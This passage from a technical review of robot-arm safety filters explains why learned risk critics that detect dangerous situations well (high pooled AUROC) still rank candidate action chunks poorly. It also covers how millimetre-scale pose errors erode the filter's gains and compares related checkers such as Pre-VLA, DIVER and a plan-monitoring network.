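Outside a simulator, a learned model has to replace the exact copy. Researchers usually judge such models by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result depends on which cases are compared.

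Suppose a robot arm makes ten decisions, each among four candidate chunks. At nine of them, the hand is in free space and every candidate is safe. At the tenth, the hand is next to a glass, and two candidates would knock it over. Two critics score the risk of each candidate.

| Critic | Score in free space | Safe candidates by the glass | Unsafe candidates by the glass | AUROC over all 40 | AUROC by the glass |
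|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1 |

Critic A has learned to score actions near glasses as dangerous. Each unsafe candidate scores higher than 36 of the 38 safe ones and ties with the other two, which gives (36 + 1)/38 = 0.97 when each tie counts as half. But A gives all four candidates near the glass the same score, so it breaks the glass half the time. B would be a useless alarm because it gives its highest scores in free space, but it picks a safe candidate whenever there is one.

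Bolla calls the first ability "detection" and the second "ranking". Bolla measures ranking only at contested decisions, which have both safe and unsafe candidates. The within-decision AUROC is the AUROC over the 16 candidates of one contested decision, averaged over all such decisions.

### Learned critics behave like critic A

Bolla trained six critics on simulator labels for all 16 candidate chunks at each of 46,202 decisions by π₀.₅. Five critics receive the chunk together with object positions, images or the policy's internal features, and the sixth receives only the state.

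On new layouts, the five critics had a pooled AUROC between 0.778 and 0.864. The critic that is not given the action also reached 0.864, so a high pooled score here shows only that a critic can detect dangerous situations. Within a decision, the five scored between 0.551 and 0.560, barely better than guessing. Training one with a loss that rewards correct ranking did not help.

The critics' scores reflect the action to some extent. At contested decisions where the nominal chunk was unsafe, the best critic picked a safe candidate 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice and 100% for the exact simulator.

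This may be partly because the critics had too few suitable examples. Only 1,641 of the training decisions, or 3.6%, were contested, and a critic can learn to rank only from those. When Bolla retrained critics on a quarter of the contested decisions and then on all of them, ranking improved slightly with more data, but the critics did not pick safe candidates detectably more often. Giving the contested decisions more weight made no measurable difference. All the data came from one policy, so the result does not rule out that a critic trained on many more contested decisions would do better.

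The collision predictor in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows a similar pattern. Its pooled AUROC is 0.88 with the action as an input and 0.84 without it. Adding the learned scores to a conventional geometric safety check raised task success by 7 points in simulation. But the researchers did not run their planned offline test of whether the candidate the model ranks highest turns out better than the policy's first choice.

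### Predicting the future instead of a score

A model could also predict where the objects will go and leave the constraints to an ordinary program. Bolla tried three such models:

- A small network that predicts object and hand positions reached a within-decision AUROC of 0.571 for the displacement constraint, based on 53 contested decisions.
- A latent world model built on DINOv2, the image encoder from the Skittles filter, scored 0.46 on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-10 taken in one order or the other with 0.45, so it did no better than guessing on either.
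- Cosmos Policy, which generates video of the expected outcome, misplaced disturbed objects by a median of 6.5 millimetres. Predicting that nothing moves gives a smaller error, 5.8 millimetres.

For the video model, Bolla read object positions from the generated frames and used them to choose among candidates at 26 contested decisions. The choice was safe 42% of the time, against 34% by chance. Errors in the generated video explain only some of the unsafe choices. With frames of the true future, the same procedure chose a safe candidate only 65% of the time, because reading positions from images adds its own error. Even the true displacements gave only 81%, since a chunk that pushes nothing can still tilt a cup or press too hard.

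### How a few millimetres undo the filter

Even with a perfect physics engine, a real robot would have to estimate where everything is. To find out how accurate those estimates must be for the filter, Bolla shifted every object the robot was not touching by a random horizontal distance before each lookahead. With a median error of 3.18 millimetres, the filter lost 70% of its safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. The LIBERO-10 figure is uncertain because its interval overlaps the one for the exact state.

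Some of this loss comes from how the filter counts violations. If the copy shows a bottle more than 5 millimetres from its original position, the filter treats the displacement constraint as already violated and doesn't count a real push as a new violation. At the largest error level, this happens to an untouched object in about 18% of draws. When Bolla removed the effect, the losses fell to 39% and 21%. These remaining losses come from wrong predictions of the motion itself.

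Ranking degrades at much smaller errors than detection does. In saved decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, with a median error of 2.35 millimetres, the filter still recognised unsafe nominal chunks very well (AUROC 0.95), but it then picked a safe alternative only 61% of the time, down from 100%. With all constraints included, an error of a hundredth of a millimetre reduced this figure to 82%. No camera measures positions that precisely, so a real robot could not have this part of the simulator's advantage.

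Real position estimators did worse than their typical error suggests. One network that estimates positions from images has a median error of 0.56 millimetres on objects outside the task, but one estimate in ten is off by more than 3.4 millimetres. Fewer than one in ten Gaussian errors with nearly the same median exceed 1 millimetre. The filter's gain was 6.5 points smaller with this network than with the Gaussian errors. The network's errors were even larger on the objects the robot handles, and in a quarter of all decisions they made a constraint appear violated at the start of the lookahead.

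FoundationPose, a widely applicable pose estimator, had median errors below 1.3 millimetres on LIBERO-Spatial. In an offline test, the filter made 26 rescues with true positions, but kept only 31% of them when it used FoundationPose's estimates.

Changing the friction by 10% also reduced correct choices on LIBERO-10, to between 64% and 69%, a bigger effect than a position error of 9 millimetres. A robot usually cannot know the friction of a mug it has never touched.

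### When no candidate is safe

Sampling more chunks often fails to produce a safe one. When π₀.₅'s nominal chunk was unsafe, none of 64 samples was safe in 43% of cases on LIBERO-Spatial and 44% on LIBERO-10. The samples are probably too similar, since they all reach past the bottle and differ only in the details. At 106 decisions where all 16 candidates were unsafe, drawing new ones solved 6% of cases, while holding the arm still solved 66%.

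That makes the fallbacks important. Bolla also ran the two parts of the filter separately. Subtracting the measured shortfalls from the full gain gives the following.

| Version of the filter | Gain on LIBERO-Spatial (points) | Gain on LIBERO-10 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full filter | 11.5 | 23.5 |
| Choosing among chunks, no fallbacks | 5.7 | 14.0 |
| Fallbacks only | 10.7 | 20.0 |

With the fallbacks alone, the filter tries the two lifting motions whenever the nominal chunk is unsafe and never evaluates the other 15 candidates. Its results are within the margin of error of the full filter's on both sets of tasks, although success on LIBERO-10 falls by 7 points instead of the full filter's 5. For this policy, choosing among many chunks adds little once the robot can lift its hand. This weakens the case that a safety model must rank the policy's own candidates, though the model still has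 to compare the nominal chunk with the two lifts at the same state.

Bolla did not test whether a learned critic could at least decide when to lift, and false alarms would be a problem. An AUROC of about 0.86 roughly corresponds to catching 80% of dangerous chunks while flagging 20% of safe ones. If 4% of nominal chunks are dangerous, about six in seven alarms would be false, and the robot would interrupt its work at more than a fifth of its decisions.

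The exact filter is also too slow for a real robot. The robot executes only 0.25 seconds of motion per decision, but on a machine with eight virtual processors, a decision took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds when the nominal chunk was safe and 5 to 8 seconds when it was not. The simulation pauses during each decision.

### Checkers that improve task success

Other researchers report clear benefits from learned checkers. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) built *Pre-VLA*, which checks each chunk before the robot runs it. A frozen multimodal network processes the instruction, images, robot state and chunk. Two small networks then use its output to estimate the chunk's quality and the probability that it is valid. If the probability is below a threshold, the policy samples another chunk, up to five in total. If all five fail, the robot runs the one with the highest estimated quality.

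The training labels come from reinforcement learning, where a value network V estimates the reward still to come. A chunk's advantage is

(reward during the chunk) + V(after) − V(before),

with future rewards discounted. Sun and colleagues set V(after) to zero if the chunk causes a collision or drops an object, and subtract a penalty if the episode fails soon afterwards. Chunks above a fixed threshold count as valid. "Valid" therefore mixes safety with progress on the task.

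On a test set of 100,459 chunks, Pre-VLA let through 2% of the invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. Sun and colleagues state that 20% of the test chunks were invalid, but the accuracy and precision they report fit a share of about 11%. These figures are pooled, so a checker like critic A could do well on them.

Sun and colleagues then ran 10,000 episodes on each of four LIBERO suites with the RynnVLA-002 policy. Pre-VLA raised average success from 30.79% to 37.62%, while picking a random chunk from several samples made little difference. They did not measure how well Pre-VLA ranks chunks at a single state, but the comparison with random choice is indirect evidence that it can. If its output depended only on the state, it would accept or reject all five chunks alike, and resampling could not improve the outcome. Pre-VLA must therefore, to some extent, select chunks that are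 more likely to complete the task, but the closed-loop results do not include a rate of safety violations. The base policy was also weak, with a success rate of only 1.1% on one suite. Each check takes about 184 milliseconds.

*DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the checker's training on states where the choice of chunk matters, an approach that Bolla says is untested for safety. It samples 32 chunks at each state and measures how much the policy's internal representations of them differ. A state where this difference is one standard deviation above the episode's average gets 1.65 times the normal weight in training. On RoboCasa, π₀.₅ succeeded in 43.1% of runs on its own, 44.1% with a random choice among 16 chunks, 50.6% with an unweighted checker and 54.7% with the weighted one. On a real arm, the weighting raised successes from 63 to 69 out of 96.

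Park and colleagues also copied the simulator at 500 states and simulated what followed each candidate. States with more spread tended to be those where the choice of candidate affected success, with a rank correlation of 0.49. This supports the choice of weights, but it doesn't show how well the finished checker ranks the candidates at those states.

These gains are compatible with Bolla's results. A slight preference for better chunks can add up over a task's many decisions, and the policy can often correct for a poor chunk later. But once a glass has fallen over, the episode is unsafe no matter what follows.

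### Checking a plan while the robot carries it out

A checker can also help without ranking candidates. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world-action model that predicts 64 actions and the images the robot should see along the way. During execution, a small network compares the latest camera image with the predicted ones, also taking the remaining actions and the instruction as input. If its confidence falls below 0.5, the robot discards the rest of the plan and requests a new one.

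The training examples of bad plans come from failed runs and from action sequences that were deliberately damaged, for example by reversing the gripper commands. A check takes 15 milliseconds because the network reuses the stored predictions, whereas an earlier method that generates a new plan with the full model each time takes 1.9 seconds.

| Setting | Method | Success | Time (s) | Plans per run |
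|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated tasks, randomised | new plan every 16 actions | 85.66% | 24.5 | 5.47 |
| 50 simulated tasks, randomised | new plan every 64 actions | 87.40% | 13.7 | 1.68 |
| 50 simulated tasks, randomised | with checker | 88.20% | 16.2 | 1.69 |
| Six tasks on a real robot | new plan every 16 actions | 65.83% | 84.4 | 25.44 |
| Six tasks on a real robot | new plan every 64 actions | 61.67% | 38.8 | 6.38 |
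| Six tasks on a real robot | with checker | 75.00% | 41.1 | 6.60 |

In simulation, planning every 64 actions instead of every 16 saves about 11 seconds per run. Adding the checker reduces that saving by 2.5 seconds and raises the success rate by less than one percentage point. The checker helps much more on the real robot, where it raises the success rate by 13 percentage points over blind execution of 64 actions and adds about two seconds per run.

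The checker only has to detect when a plan has gone wrong, because the robot then takes a new image and replans from it. It doesn't have to distinguish between several chunks at the same state, so Wang and colleagues measure detection. Over about 2,000 episodes, the checker predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.786. In matched runs without the checker, the robot failed in 77.8% of cases where the checker would have called for a new plan and 31.6% of cases where it would have let the robot continue.
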